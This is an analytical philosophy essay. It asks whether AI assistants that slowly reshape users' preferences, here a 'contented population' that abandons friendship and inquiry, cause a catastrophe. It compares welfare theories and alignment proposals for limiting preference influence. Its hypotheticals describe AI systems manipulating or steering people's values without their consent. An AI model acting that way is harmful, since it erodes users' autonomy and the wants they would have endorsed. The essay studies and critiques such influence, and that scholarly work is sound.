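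By this list, the contented population has lost a great deal, although nobody there notices. Its members rarely see their friends, have given up inquiry and attempt nothing difficult. They are still healthy, and their stories and music presumably give them some aesthetic experience. Their autonomy is harder to judge. For Reichlin, autonomy means directing one's life by one's own values and plans. These people live by their own values, but they leave nearly all the planning to their assistants and no longer govern themselves. Philosophers also disagree about whether religion, virtue and play belong on the list. If play does, the overall loss is smaller, because the contented population has plenty of it.

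Perfectionists explain everything that is good for people by a single idea, that a good life develops and uses the capacities that belong to human nature. According to Reichlin, traditional perfectionists also hold up one ideal, such as the life of reason, and often prize what only humans can do. Such a perfectionist would probably judge the contented population more harshly than a list theorist would, since health and music do little to make up for an unused mind. On this view, Mira's life is worse because she never works through a geometry proof, though she still could.

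The perfectionist verdict becomes less clear if the change alters human nature itself. After many generations, people might be born unable to follow a long proof or keep up a difficult friendship. A perfectionist could then conclude that these people fully realise their own, simpler nature, and so judge greater damage more favourably than lesser damage. To avoid this, perfectionists need a reason to preserve human nature as it was. A theory of what is good for beings with a given nature does not obviously provide one.

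Hedonists hold that the only good is pleasant experience and the only evil is unpleasant experience. Their view is objective in the sense used here because it can overrule what people care about. The blog post *Confusing Welfare and Happiness* (2009) makes this point against hedonists who accuse objective theories of ignoring people's considered views about their good. If someone cares more about truth than about happiness, a hedonist will still insist that happiness is what is good for them.

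Reichlin nevertheless classes hedonism as subjective, because an experience is pleasant only if the person having it enjoys or welcomes it. Heathwood adds that if pleasure is simply experience that people want while they are having it, hedonism may turn out to be a desire theory. Even then, pleasure depends on how people respond to an experience at the time, not on what they want from their lives. Mira's earlier wish to remain a friend to her friends therefore doesn't count on either reading.

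A hedonist may therefore find nothing wrong with what happened to her. Her old life included quarrels, lost elections and nights of failure, and her new one is pleasant all day. But people can be content while feeling little pleasure. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought raise the possibility of future beings who have all their preferences satisfied but little positive experience. If the assistants lowered people's wants until faint amusement satisfied them, a hedonist should count the change as a loss.

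These theories have seldom disagreed so sharply about practical questions. Money, education and health help people according to all of them, and most of the objective goods that people want also make them feel better. In a footnote to *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the theories to curves that pass through the same few points, which represent familiar cases where most people's intuitions agree, but take very different values elsewhere. A technology that can change what people enjoy and want would take us beyond those familiar cases.

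### Getting what one wants and doing badly

The best-known objection to hedonism is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine could give people any experiences they like. While floating in a tank, they would feel as though they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we have good reasons not to plug in for life. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank hardly is.

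Someone who thinks value lies in satisfied preferences can agree with Nozick, because a person who wants real friends and gets simulated ones has not got what they want. This explanation no longer works if the technicians first alter a customer so that she wants only the experiences and no longer cares whether her friends exist, since she then gets everything she wants in the tank. If she is still badly off, satisfying her preferences was not enough. The contented population resembles this customer, except that its members know their stories are fiction.

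People's intuitions about the machine may partly reflect attachment to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they were already living in such a machine and could leave, and many said they would stay. A similar bias could explain why the contented population turns down the old life, so its refusal is weak evidence that the new life is better.

Hardship can also bring people's wants into line with a bad situation. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour to illustrate how people's wants can shrink to fit what is available, through a process they do not control or notice. The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to lasting poverty. People with no hope of improvement may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a survey of their satisfaction would hide how deprived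 they are. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum concluded that even well-informed preferences are the wrong measure of how people are doing, and instead proposed a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do and be.

Philosophers call wants of this kind adaptive preferences. A defender of the preference-satisfaction account can reply that many of them are not really preferences for the bad situation. A woman who stays with a violent husband may think that poverty would be worse, and would leave if she had money and somewhere to go. Her marriage gives her less than she wants, so the account can explain why she is badly off. This reply does not help with the contented population, because its members could return to their old lives but choose not to.

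But the contented population does not fit the standard descriptions of adaptive preferences either, because the things they have stopped wanting are still available to them. Nussbaum's list is meant to measure what people are able to do, and these people are still able to make friends, study and stand for election. If being able to do these things is enough, they have lost much less than a list of goods suggests. Serene Khader's later definition requires that a preference conflict with basic flourishing, that it form in conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and that the person might give it up after reflection or in better conditions. The first requirement is met if friendship and inquiry are part of basic flourishing. The second is debatable because these people live in such comfort, and nobody knows whether the third is met because they decline to test it.

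Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if typical adaptive preferences are objectionable, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Few people would pity a dancer for coming to love teaching after her knees give out, but we would pity her if she came to accept regular beatings. The obvious difference is that beatings are bad for people. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) replies to Dorsey with a rival explanation, but acknowledges that philosophers agree very little about what makes these preferences a problem. If Dorsey is right, the cases show that most of us already believe some goods are objective, but they cannot serve as independent proof of that belief.

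Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for someone from one point in time and bad from another. After an experience transforms a person, what she now prefers can be better for her than the alternatives, even though, from her standpoint before the experience, a different transformation might have been better. Terlazzo thinks this holds on all the most widely defended accounts of well-being. On this view, an evening of stories may now do Mira more good than a dinner that would bore her, even though it would have been better for her to become someone who loved the dinner.

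### Improvements that people would have refused

The contented population's history could also run in reverse. People grow up wanting only easy entertainment and would be horrified to give it up. New assistants gradually give them a taste for company and difficult problems. After thirty years, they argue with friends, run for office and work on geometry late into the night. On a list theory, their lives have improved greatly, even though the change was as unwanted as Mira's.

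Preferences still matter on an objective account because they influence what people pursue. People seldom keep up friendships they do not want or learn much about things that bore them. An AI system designed to promote objective goods would therefore have a strong reason to change what people want. Some of these changes look attractive even now. If an assistant slowly weakened a man's contempt for his neighbours, he might have better friendships and understand the people around him more accurately, even if he would have refused the change.

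In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts people who think a great future must carry on recognisably human values with people who think it would have to differ radically from the present, including in the values that guide it. An objective account is compatible with both views, since it does not treat the survival of today's values as good in itself.

The presence of autonomy on the list might seem to rule out unwanted improvements, but that depends on how much weight it has. Suppose we score each good from 0 to 1, and the reverse change raises friendship, knowledge and achievement from 0.2 to 0.8 each, while health and aesthetic experience stay the same. The total gain is 1.8. Suppose also that being steered in this way lowers people's autonomy from 0.8 to 0.5. If autonomy has weight w and each of the other goods has weight 1, the change is bad overall only if:

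0.3w > 1.8

Autonomy would have to matter more than six times as much as friendship. Even if the assistants destroyed autonomy completely, it would still have to matter 2.25 times as much as friendship.

A short intervention is even harder to rule out on grounds of autonomy. Suppose the assistants change someone within a year, during which she has no autonomy, and then leave her alone for 49 years with the new preferences. She loses 0.8w in the first year and gains 1.8 in each later year, or about 88 in total. Autonomy would need about 110 times the weight of friendship for the change to be bad for her overall. At that weight, losing a hundredth of one's autonomy would be worse than going from all the friendship anyone could want to none. Few people value autonomy that highly. Reichlin does not rank the goods, and thinks that autonomy may be worth less to people who find decisions painful.

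Autonomy could count in favour of the intervention. People who run their own affairs have more autonomy than people whose assistants plan everything, so a year of steering might increase the total over a lifetime. Forbidding such changes in principle requires treating autonomy as a limit on how anyone may change another person, rather than as one more good to add up.

### Goods that leave people cold

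Mira could reasonably ask how friendship can be good for her if nothing in her responds to it. This is the alienation objection. Heathwood connects it with Peter Railton's principle that whatever is good for a person must have some link to what they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. Many people find this obvious, since it is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her something that will never move her.

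Reichlin replies by tying the goods on the list to people's responses, without claiming that those responses create their value. A good belongs on the list if most people want it most of the time, most who have it enjoy it even if they did not want it beforehand, the satisfaction lasts, people can come to appreciate it after overlooking it, and they miss it deeply when they lose it. For example, a shy person who never wanted friends may be persuaded to make some and discover that life is better with them. On this view, most people who feel alienated from a good would stop feeling so once they experienced it, though Reichlin allows that a few might not.

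The contented population is a difficult case for this test. Hardly anyone there wants friendship, and people who used to have it do not miss it. If we asked only them, friendship would fail the first and last conditions, while easy entertainment might well pass all five. Reichlin can answer that wants are only evidence of what is good, and that goodness depends on basic features of human nature, such as our being social animals. Evidence from one unusual population should then count for less than evidence from the rest of history.

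That answer is convincing as long as human nature itself has not changed. Reichlin's account can explain why Mira is badly off without her friends if a few months of help would restore her pleasure in them. But if no help would restore it, the claim that friendship is still good for her is much harder to defend.

Mira may still have suffered a misfortune. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. Others meet all his needs, and he has no wish to be different. Nagel thought this was a terrible misfortune for the adult, though the same condition is no misfortune for an actual infant. The misfortune lies in the gap between the life he has and the life he could have had. The same reasoning could apply to Mira even if friendship can no longer do her any good, and to her grandchildren if they would have been capable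 of richer lives with a different upbringing.

Someone may accept that certain things are good for everyone but doubt that anybody has the authority to list them. The philosopher Voorhoeve sets out a demand for neutrality. Under this demand, because reasonable people disagree about what makes a life go well, a conception of welfare should avoid ranking any one of their views above the others, as far as reasonably possible. It should also include what each person wants for herself and reflect how important those things are to her. An objective list will not always do this.

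Reichlin points out that the lists overlap more than critics suggest. Friendship, knowledge and achievement appear on all of them, and the lists rest on judgements that ordinary people make when they think carefully about their lives. Knowing what is good for someone is also different from having the right to impose it. A doctor may be sure that smoking harms a patient and still have no right to take away the cigarettes.

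The objection is more worrying if developers build a list of objective goods into AI systems that can change people's tastes. An assistant that promotes a faulty list, like one that serves a faulty ideal standard, could remove opposition to the list. If the list wrongly left out religion, for example, users might gradually become indifferent to religion. But leaving out objective goods would not make an assistant neutral, since training for user approval can also change what people want.

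### Goods that count only if people endorse them

Hybrid theories hold that value depends on both an objective standard and people's attitudes. On a simple version, a good makes someone's life better only if they endorse or enjoy it. Richard Arneson argued against this requirement by imagining Samantha, who deeply loves someone and is loved in return, but has no positive attitude towards the relationship. Arneson thought the love made her life better anyway. Reichlin doubts that the case is possible, because someone who did not endorse the relationship in any way could not deeply love the other person. If Reichlin is right, friendship and love already include some endorsement, and a list theory is closer to a hybrid than it first appears.

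To compare these theories, let g be how much objective good a life contains and e how much the person enjoys and endorses it, each on an invented scale from 0 to 1. A list theorist judges the life only by g, and a hedonist, roughly, only by e. On a simple hybrid theory, the life's value is g × e.

| Mira's life | List (g) | Hedonism (e) | Hybrid (g × e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old life | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
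| Contented life | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Old activities forced on her after the change | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| The same, once an assistant has made her love them | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

On the hybrid theory, the original change is a loss because Mira's enthusiasm cannot make up for how little her new life contains. Forcing the old activities on her would make things even worse, which answers the alienation objection. But the life in the last row has the highest hybrid score, and no life ranks above it on either of the other theories. If an AI system can produce endorsement, a hybrid theory gives it a reason to do so.

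Refusing to count manufactured endorsement is hard to justify, because people deliberately produce new tastes all the time. Heathwood quotes James Griffin's remark that giving him caviar now would do him no favour, unless it were part of training his palate. A music teacher trains a pupil to love pieces that sounded like noise at first, and nobody thinks the pupil's later enjoyment is worthless.

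A more promising distinction is whether the endorsement responds to the good itself. The pupil comes to love the music by hearing more of what is in it. A method that could have made her equally devoted to counting blades of grass would fail the earlier test for corrupted reflection, because it could have produced any result. But such a test concerns how she acquired the preference, and it can't be derived from the objective list or the strength of her endorsement.

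### What slightly wrong values could cost

A catastrophe concerns the whole future, so an objective account must also specify how much of the future's possible value the change removes. *Better Futures* (MacAskill and colleagues, 2025), a series of essays, argues that humanity could avoid every obvious disaster and still lose most of what it might have achieved. It assigns 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It values other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two, so a future is worth 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

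Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) gives an example, close to MacAskill's own estimates, in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and would achieve 10 per cent of the best feasible value if it survived. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much value as removing all the risk to survival. MacAskill thinks the main argument against prioritising better futures is that it is hard to find anything useful to do to bring them about.

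MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a pleasant and peaceful future could be worth so little because its value may be the product of several factors, so a very low score on one can make the whole value low. In one of their examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. In another, five factors each fall at random between 0 and 1. A future better than three-quarters of the others then has a value of about 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them has a value of about 0.48.

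Whether the scores for each good are added or multiplied greatly affects how much value the contented population loses. Suppose it scores 1 for health, safety and enjoyment, but 0.1 for friendship and 0.1 for inquiry. The average is 0.64, so if the alternative was a future that scored 1 on everything, the change removes 36 per cent of the possible value. That falls short of a catastrophe even at Greaves's lower threshold. If the scores are multiplied, the value is 0.01 and the change removes 99 per cent. To judge whether the change is a catastrophe, one therefore needs to know which goods count and whether plenty of one can make up for a lack of another.

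MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people could shape their own preferences, and those of their children, so that they are all highly satisfied with circumstances that are mediocre compared with what was possible.

The essay calls a moral view "fussy" if, on that view, very few futures are worth more than half as much as the best feasible one. On many such views, value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's possible reach, so even an ideal civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the value it could. If they stay on Earth, the contented population and the society it replaced are both worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible future. The change is a catastrophe only if the earlier people, or their descendants, would have made much better use of the resources beyond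 Earth.

A hedonist with a fussy view could therefore still call the contented population a catastrophe, because its stories and games may provide far less pleasure than future minds could feel. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. Many list theorists would see that future as an almost total loss, while a hedonist might see a future of friendship, striving and discovery as a tremendous waste of resources. But the hedonist's objection to the contented population has nothing to do with what Mira gave up, since keeping the old way of life forever could be just as great a failure.

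On some less demanding moral views, value has an upper limit low enough for humanity to approach it with modest resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that a wide range of futures then count as great only if one subtracts the bad things from the good before applying the limit. They doubt views that subtract first, partly because a tiny shift in the balance of good and bad could then move a vast civilisation from no better than extinction to nearly ideal. A reader of their 2025 summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the sudden shift, but thought it would probably make near-term extinction look very good in expectation. If the proposal works, a small contented population is not a failure just because it is small, and its value depends mainly on how well its members live.

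In the same discussion, Carl Shulman argued that extreme fragility would weaken the case for trying to improve the future. If many factors all have to go right, fixing one still leaves the rest wrong, and the future's value might rise only from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth. Protecting worlds in which people would otherwise get things right, for example by preventing a permanent dictatorship, would be more valuable. MacAskill replied that the point holds if there are a hundred factors but may not if there are five, and that people could also try to improve all the factors together. Shulman's argument supports worrying about preference change if the change would interrupt a society that was on its way to correcting its mistakes.

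*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the product model leaves out futures worse than extinction, such as one that spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. If people with ambition and curiosity might do terrible things on a vast scale, the contented population, which is harmless and stays at home, could be better than the average alternative, even on a list that values ambition and curiosity. Moorhouse says he and MacAskill set negative futures aside to keep the argument focused, and that they do not think such futures very unlikely.

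Other critics question the priority the essays give to improving good futures. In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, one reader argues that estimates of the risk of AI disaster below 10 per cent are indefensible. MacAskill concedes there that the argument for this priority fails for anyone who thinks the risk is very high. Another reader notes that few actions reliably improve the long-run quality of the future, while preventing extinction is comparatively dependable.

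Moorhouse warns that low scores can also mislead, because a future worth a tiny fraction of the best possible one may sound barren and yet be far better than the present, with more joy, freedom and discovery than ever before.

A reader in the discussion thread would rather have people improve their institutions and judgement than aim for a particular future. People would then get better at moving towards good futures, without expecting to reach the best one. MacAskill's own proposal is similar. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like, and recommends aiming for "viatopia", a condition from which society can guide itself towards them. Viatopia would probably combine very low existential risk with a variety of moral views, many open possibilities and careful collective decisions. The contented population might have the low existential risk, but it has only one way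 of life and has stopped making collective decisions.

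## If the wrong lies in how the preferences were changed

Nora Ammann describes three people who start with no taste for jazz and end up loving it. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens closely for weeks until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. Finley watches whatever a recommender system suggests and is obsessed with jazz within a few weeks. All three now love the same music to the same degree, but most people would say that something went wrong for Elsa, and perhaps for Finley.

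On a process view, the wrong lies in how the preferences came about. Someone who holds this view can object to a change without ranking the new preferences against the old ones, whereas the other accounts require some form of ranking. But it is less clear how a fault in the process could deprive humanity of most of the value of its future.

### Whether people can steer the change

Ammann models the legitimacy of a change in values on that of political institutions, which depends on their procedures and not on whether their decisions are good. The test is how far the person determined the change, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it along the way. Daniel could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have chosen her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods took away much of her power to turn back. Finley is an intermediate case. Nobody forced them to watch, but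 they never set out to love jazz, and compulsive viewing makes it harder to stop and think. Legitimacy therefore comes in degrees, and Ammann offers the test as a starting point for a fuller account.

The test rules out some good changes. A person might welcome a change both beforehand and on reflection, and still be safer if they could not turn back partway through. One reader compared such changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. The test would even rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow opt out. Ammann would rather lose such benefits than risk the much worse outcomes that might follow from abandoning the test.

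It may also allow some terrible changes. Another reader imagined a pill that makes a pacifist 1 per cent more like a mass murderer and comes with $1 million. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept. The pacifist chooses to take each pill and can stop at any time, yet may end up a killer.

The contented population's preferences changed in a similar way. Its members could have stopped using their assistants at any point, and they can still get help recovering their old tastes. If a change is legitimate as long as people could change course, theirs looks close to legitimate. But the change also made them less interested in asking where they were heading. Ammann's treatment of Finley suggests that this should count against it, since anything that makes people less able to reflect on a change makes the change less legitimate.

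### Whether people would have accepted it

The meta-preference test depends on what people wanted for themselves before the change, including both which preferences they wanted to have and how they wanted their preferences to change. Franklin and colleagues call wishes about how preferences change "preference-change preferences".

The paper draws on two explanations of why some methods of changing preferences are objectionable. On the first, subliminal influence violates people's autonomy because they cannot correctly understand why they have the preferences it gives them. On the second, influence is manipulative when it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The first explanation hardly applies to the contented population, because its members can learn how they actually changed. The second may apply, because nobody ever asked them to think about the change as a whole.

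The contented population clearly fails the meta-preference test, since its members would have refused the change if they had foreseen it. But the way their preferences changed might largely pass Ammann's test.

Meta-preferences can't settle the matter alone, though. Franklin and colleagues note that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A man who vaguely wishes he liked opera has little reason to give up the folk songs he loves. Meta-preferences are also shaped by a person's past. If Elsa had grown up in the cult, she might want never to hear an argument against it, and the test would then protect the cult's influence over her. An assistant could exploit the same weakness by first making its users relaxed about how they change. Anyone applying the test therefore has to ask how people came by their meta-preferences, which brings back Ammann's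 question.

### Do ultimate values ever change?

One reader rejected the starting point of Ammann's argument, holding that people's ultimate values are the ones they would never want to lose or alter. On this view, what looks like a change in values is only a change in the means of achieving them. Perhaps Daniel always wanted pleasure and has just learned that jazz provides it.

Ammann replies that one can always invent a deeper value to explain away a change. If Daniel had come to love opera, or had given up music altogether, the wish for pleasure would have explained that equally well, so we can't use it to predict what he will come to care about. Ammann also imagines a child who hates violence and might grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that only a powerful state can keep the peace. If her experiences determine which view she adopts, neither was already latent in her as a child.

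Another argument is that people keep facing situations they have no view on. Modern contraception, for example, raised new questions about sex, marriage and the role of women. This argument is less persuasive, because people might have answered those questions by applying values they already held.

Even if the objection were correct, the problem would remain. The reader accepted that ultimate values may include values about how one's other values should change, and that real people are confused about their values and do drift. An assistant could then wrong its users by changing their lesser values in ways their ultimate values forbid, which is the same standard as the meta-preference test.

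### Rules based on what would happen without the AI

*The Value Change Problem (sequence)* sums up Ammann's demand that developers ensure AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that this matters more as AI systems get better at affecting how people's values develop. But developers cannot simply train a system to be legitimate. Carroll and colleagues examine rules that avoid the word "legitimate" and instead compare the user with the person they would have been if the system had done nothing.

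One of these rules, the natural shifts reward, scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the AI:

Σₜ Σθ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

P is the probability that the person would be in cognitive state θ at step t if the system did nothing. Suppose that, without an assistant, Mira would have a 70 per cent chance of caring mainly about her friends at forty and a 30 per cent chance of caring mainly about her work. Her assistant's score that year would give the first outlook a weight of 70 per cent and the second a weight of 30 per cent. The assistant therefore gains nothing by making her easier to please, and it does not hold her to what she wanted at twenty. The rule also does better than initial reward when Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist. The system shows him one more theory and then leaves him alone, because he would have recovered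 by the next step without the system.

Derek is no better off under this rule, because left to himself he would go on wanting to be a poet. The rule also denies people help that would make them better off than they would be if left alone. For example, Diana would have stayed tired on the couch, so under the rule her trainer never nudges her.

A stricter rule lets the system raise the person's ratings from moment to moment only if every path their cognitive states could take remains exactly as likely as it would have been if the system had done nothing. This protects both Bob and Derek, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it leaves the system unable to do anything. Cognitive states include beliefs, so even telling someone a useful fact could break the rule. If a recruiter were drawing a lonely young man into a violent group, the rule would forbid the man's AI assistant from talking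 him out of joining, because he would have joined without the AI.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, starts with the policies that are unambiguously desirable, meaning that no version of the person would prefer inaction. It then selects one of these that can't be improved for one version of the person without becoming worse for another. This allows welcome influence, which is the purpose of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot, but the tired Diana can still veto the nudge. If inaction is the only policy that qualifies, Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers ask whether they should build the system at all.

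All three rules depend on knowing what would have happened without the AI, which becomes very hard once everyone uses it. Suppose Mira's interest in company, on a scale from 0 to 10, would stay at 8 in a world without assistants. If everyone except her had one, it would fall to 3, because her friends would stop calling. If she had one too, it would fall to 2. If "without the AI" means taking away only Mira's assistant, that assistant has lowered her interest by one point. Every assistant in town could pass such a test, even though together they have lowered it by six. Comparing her with how she would be in a world without assistants would reveal the full change, but nobody can observe that world. Carroll and colleagues advise particular caution about influence where inaction is hard to define, which may nearly always be the case for assistants in everyday use.

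### Limits on size and speed

A developer could instead allow some influence and limit how much. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems cannot avoid shaping preferences and that this is not bad in itself. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with those under a reference policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here θₜ is the person's preference state at time t, E is the average over the ways things might go, and d measures distance. The system must keep the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period within a budget, B, and each Δ(t) at or below a cap, δ_max. The reference policy can be inaction, but for an educational system it could instead be what a human tutor would do.

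This approach is good at catching slow drift because it compares people with the reference course rather than with how they were the week before. Suppose an assistant lowers Mira's interest in company by 0.1 points a week, the budget is 100 and the cap is 5. No single week's change looks alarming, but the gaps add up to 99 after 44 weeks, and the total exceeds the budget the following week.

The budget heavily restricts good changes for the same reason. If an assistant gives someone a lasting love of music, and this puts their preferences 2 points away from what the reference policy would have produced, the gap uses 2 points of the budget every week and exhausts it in 50 weeks. Over a long enough period, a fixed budget rules out almost any lasting change that the reference policy would not have produced, however welcome. The measure also leaves out direction, so a shift towards cruelty uses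 as much of the budget as an equal shift towards kindness.

Harmful influence can also stay within the cap. The formula compares averages, so an assistant that was equally likely to raise Mira's interest in company from 5 to 10 or to lower it from 5 to 0 would have a divergence of zero. Kanwal and Tran present the cap as a limit on speed, but it limits only the size of the gap, so an assistant could open a gap of 5 points in a single week without exceeding the cap. A speed limit would restrict how much the gap can grow from one step to the next.

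Kanwal and Tran add four other requirements, but the contented population could satisfy most of them. People should look back on their course with approval, and these people do. The system should not make their factual beliefs less accurate, and their assistants tell the truth. Short-term wants should not clash with longer-term goals, identity and values, and once the change is complete, nothing these people want conflicts. When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open, but these assistants are rarely unsure. The objection to this case therefore depends almost entirely on the limit on influence, and Kanwal and Tran do not say how large the budget should be. They also acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable where people's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

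### Norms that fit the role

People already judge influence by the role of whoever exerts it. A music teacher may try to change what a pupil loves, while a piano tuner who did the same would be overstepping. This distinction can separate Bob's case from Diana's, even though their scores are identical. Diana signed up for a personal trainer, and nudging tired people is part of a trainer's job. Bob's news feed turned him into a conspiracy theorist, which nobody asks a news feed to do.

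In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues propose building on norms of this kind. They would align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate and agree on those standards. They see preferences only as stand-ins for values, norms and reasons. When people hired to rate a chatbot pick the better of two answers, they mostly judge whether an answer is good for its kind, so their choices tell us little about what the chatbot's users want from life.

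The proposal doesn't require calculating how each user would have developed without AI. It also allows a tutor more influence than a shopping assistant. But a general-purpose assistant may be tutor, secretary, confidant and entertainer within an hour, and these roles permit different things. Role norms can also be bad. Governesses once had the job of training girls to be obedient, and most of the adults concerned approved.

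Agreement protects people only while they still care about what they are agreeing to. If the contented population renegotiated the norms for its assistants, it would probably ask for more of what the assistants already do. Norms agreed before the change could forbid assistants from wearing down their users' interest in other people, but someone would have to keep enforcing those norms after most users had stopped minding the loss.

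### When an assistant holds people back

Any rule strict enough to prevent corruption may also prevent growth. Ammann argues that preventing growth is itself a wrong. A society that stopped people from exploring new ways of life would be authoritarian even if it never changed anyone's mind, because it would subject people to arbitrary power and deny them a say in who they become. Ammann also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

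An assistant could interfere with that ability just by serving its user's stated values well. Ammann builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which putting a value into explicit terms, such as a score, narrows what people pay attention to. School grades, for instance, can crowd out curiosity and wisdom. Suppose a company has an AI system screen job applications using the company's existing criteria. A human reader might notice an unusual applicant and realise that the company had been looking for the wrong thing. The AI passes over that applicant more reliably than a person would, so the company never finds out. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby may hear only about hobbies like their old ones.

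Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated what might happen if everybody had an assistant that drew them back towards their past values. Most runs had 1,000 users, each with values represented by 60 numbers. As social conditions changed, so did the set of values that worked best in them. At each step, users learned from experience and moved towards the new best values. They also moved towards their neighbours' values and back towards their assistant's record of their past values, which the assistant updated after a delay.

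The strength of the assistant's pull is α, which the paper calls alignment strength. λ is the speed at which the assistant updates its record, and w is the speed at which the user learns from experience. If the best values move at a constant velocity v, a single user eventually trails them by a constant distance:

lag = v · (α + λ) / (λ · w)

The values in the table come from the paper's single-user equations with the default settings, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. The last column is for a version in which institutions also adapt to what people value, on the assumption that they adapt as fast as people learn.

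| Assistant's pull (α) | Steps behind, under steady change | Steps to close 90% of the gap after a sudden change | Pace of social change, as a share of what outside pressures alone would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | about 46 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 40 | about 98 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 120 | about 287 | 1/7 |

In the model, any fixed pull above zero made things worse, and a stronger pull always did more harm. Tomašev and colleagues call the effect in the last column double stagnation, because assistants hold back users, who then hold back their institutions. People may not notice, because the gap between a user's values and the assistant's record depends on how fast the assistant updates, not on how strongly it pulls. A user 120 steps behind therefore finds the assistant as well matched as a user 40 steps behind does, and keeps using it.

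The model is better evidence for delay than for permanent value lock-in. In one run with an extreme shock, the strongly anchored users seemed trapped in their old values, but the run ended 120 steps after the shock. By the equations for a single user, the gap would still be closing at that point, with more than a third of it left. Faster updating shortens the lag. With α at 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts it from 120 steps to 40.

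The model's most important assumption is that the values favoured by current conditions are the right ones to move towards. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring could protect people if conditions were eroding human rights, for example. It could also protect the contented population. Everything around Mira rewards easy entertainment, so an assistant that kept drawing her back towards her friends would count as a drag in the simulation, but it might save her from a change she would have refused.

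Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that relaxes its pull when the user is far from the best values and restores it once the user has caught up. This requires the assistant to know what the best values are, and the paper suggests that in practice the assistant would rely on indirect signals. If the signal were what most people now value, the assistant would relax its pull on Mira just as her neighbours' values moved away from hers.

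The paper also objects that assistants that learn only from the past give no weight to a person's future selves. It takes this idea from Pettigrew's proposal to average the values of past, present and future selves, which grew out of a decision about whether to adopt a child (*Choosing for Changing Selves I*). But an assistant can help determine which future selves a person has, so if it gives weight to the ones it expects to produce, it has a reason to approve of its own influence. The process view suggests giving weight only to future selves that the person could reach by legitimate steps, so a developer would still need a way to test which steps are legitimate.

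### Can a wrong of process be a catastrophe?

One way to condemn manipulation is to appeal to a moral constraint, a rule that forbids an act even when it would do more good than harm. Such a constraint would forbid a company to manipulate its users into a happier life. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* points out that a purely personal constraint forbids each of us to manipulate people but gives us no reason to stop others from doing so. One could add a duty to prevent manipulation by others. St. Jules then asks what purpose the constraint serves if the manipulated person ends up better off.

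One practical answer is that ignoring people's consent usually turns out badly for them, and another is that it damages trust and cooperation. St. Jules accepts these reasons but thinks they leave something out, since the change seems worse for the person even when everything goes to plan. A defender of constraints could say that constraints protect people's authority over their own lives, which is different from their welfare. If a surgeon is about to operate on a patient who has refused, a nurse has a reason to intervene even if the operation would help. On this account, regulators could have a similar reason to stop a company from manipulating its users.

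Even if manipulating people violates a moral constraint, we can infer little from that about how much value is lost. Manipulating everyone alive might be the greatest injustice in history and still leave the future as valuable as before. Someone also has to violate the constraint. Nobody in the contented population's history set out to manipulate anyone, so the developers might at most have been negligent.

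We could also treat manipulation as something bad that everyone should try to reduce. That would explain why outsiders should prevent it, but it could also justify manipulating some people to spare others. For example, a government might covertly manipulate a million citizens into distrusting persuasive AI to protect ten million others from being manipulated by it. Someone who wants as little manipulation as possible should approve, while a constraint against manipulating people forbids it.

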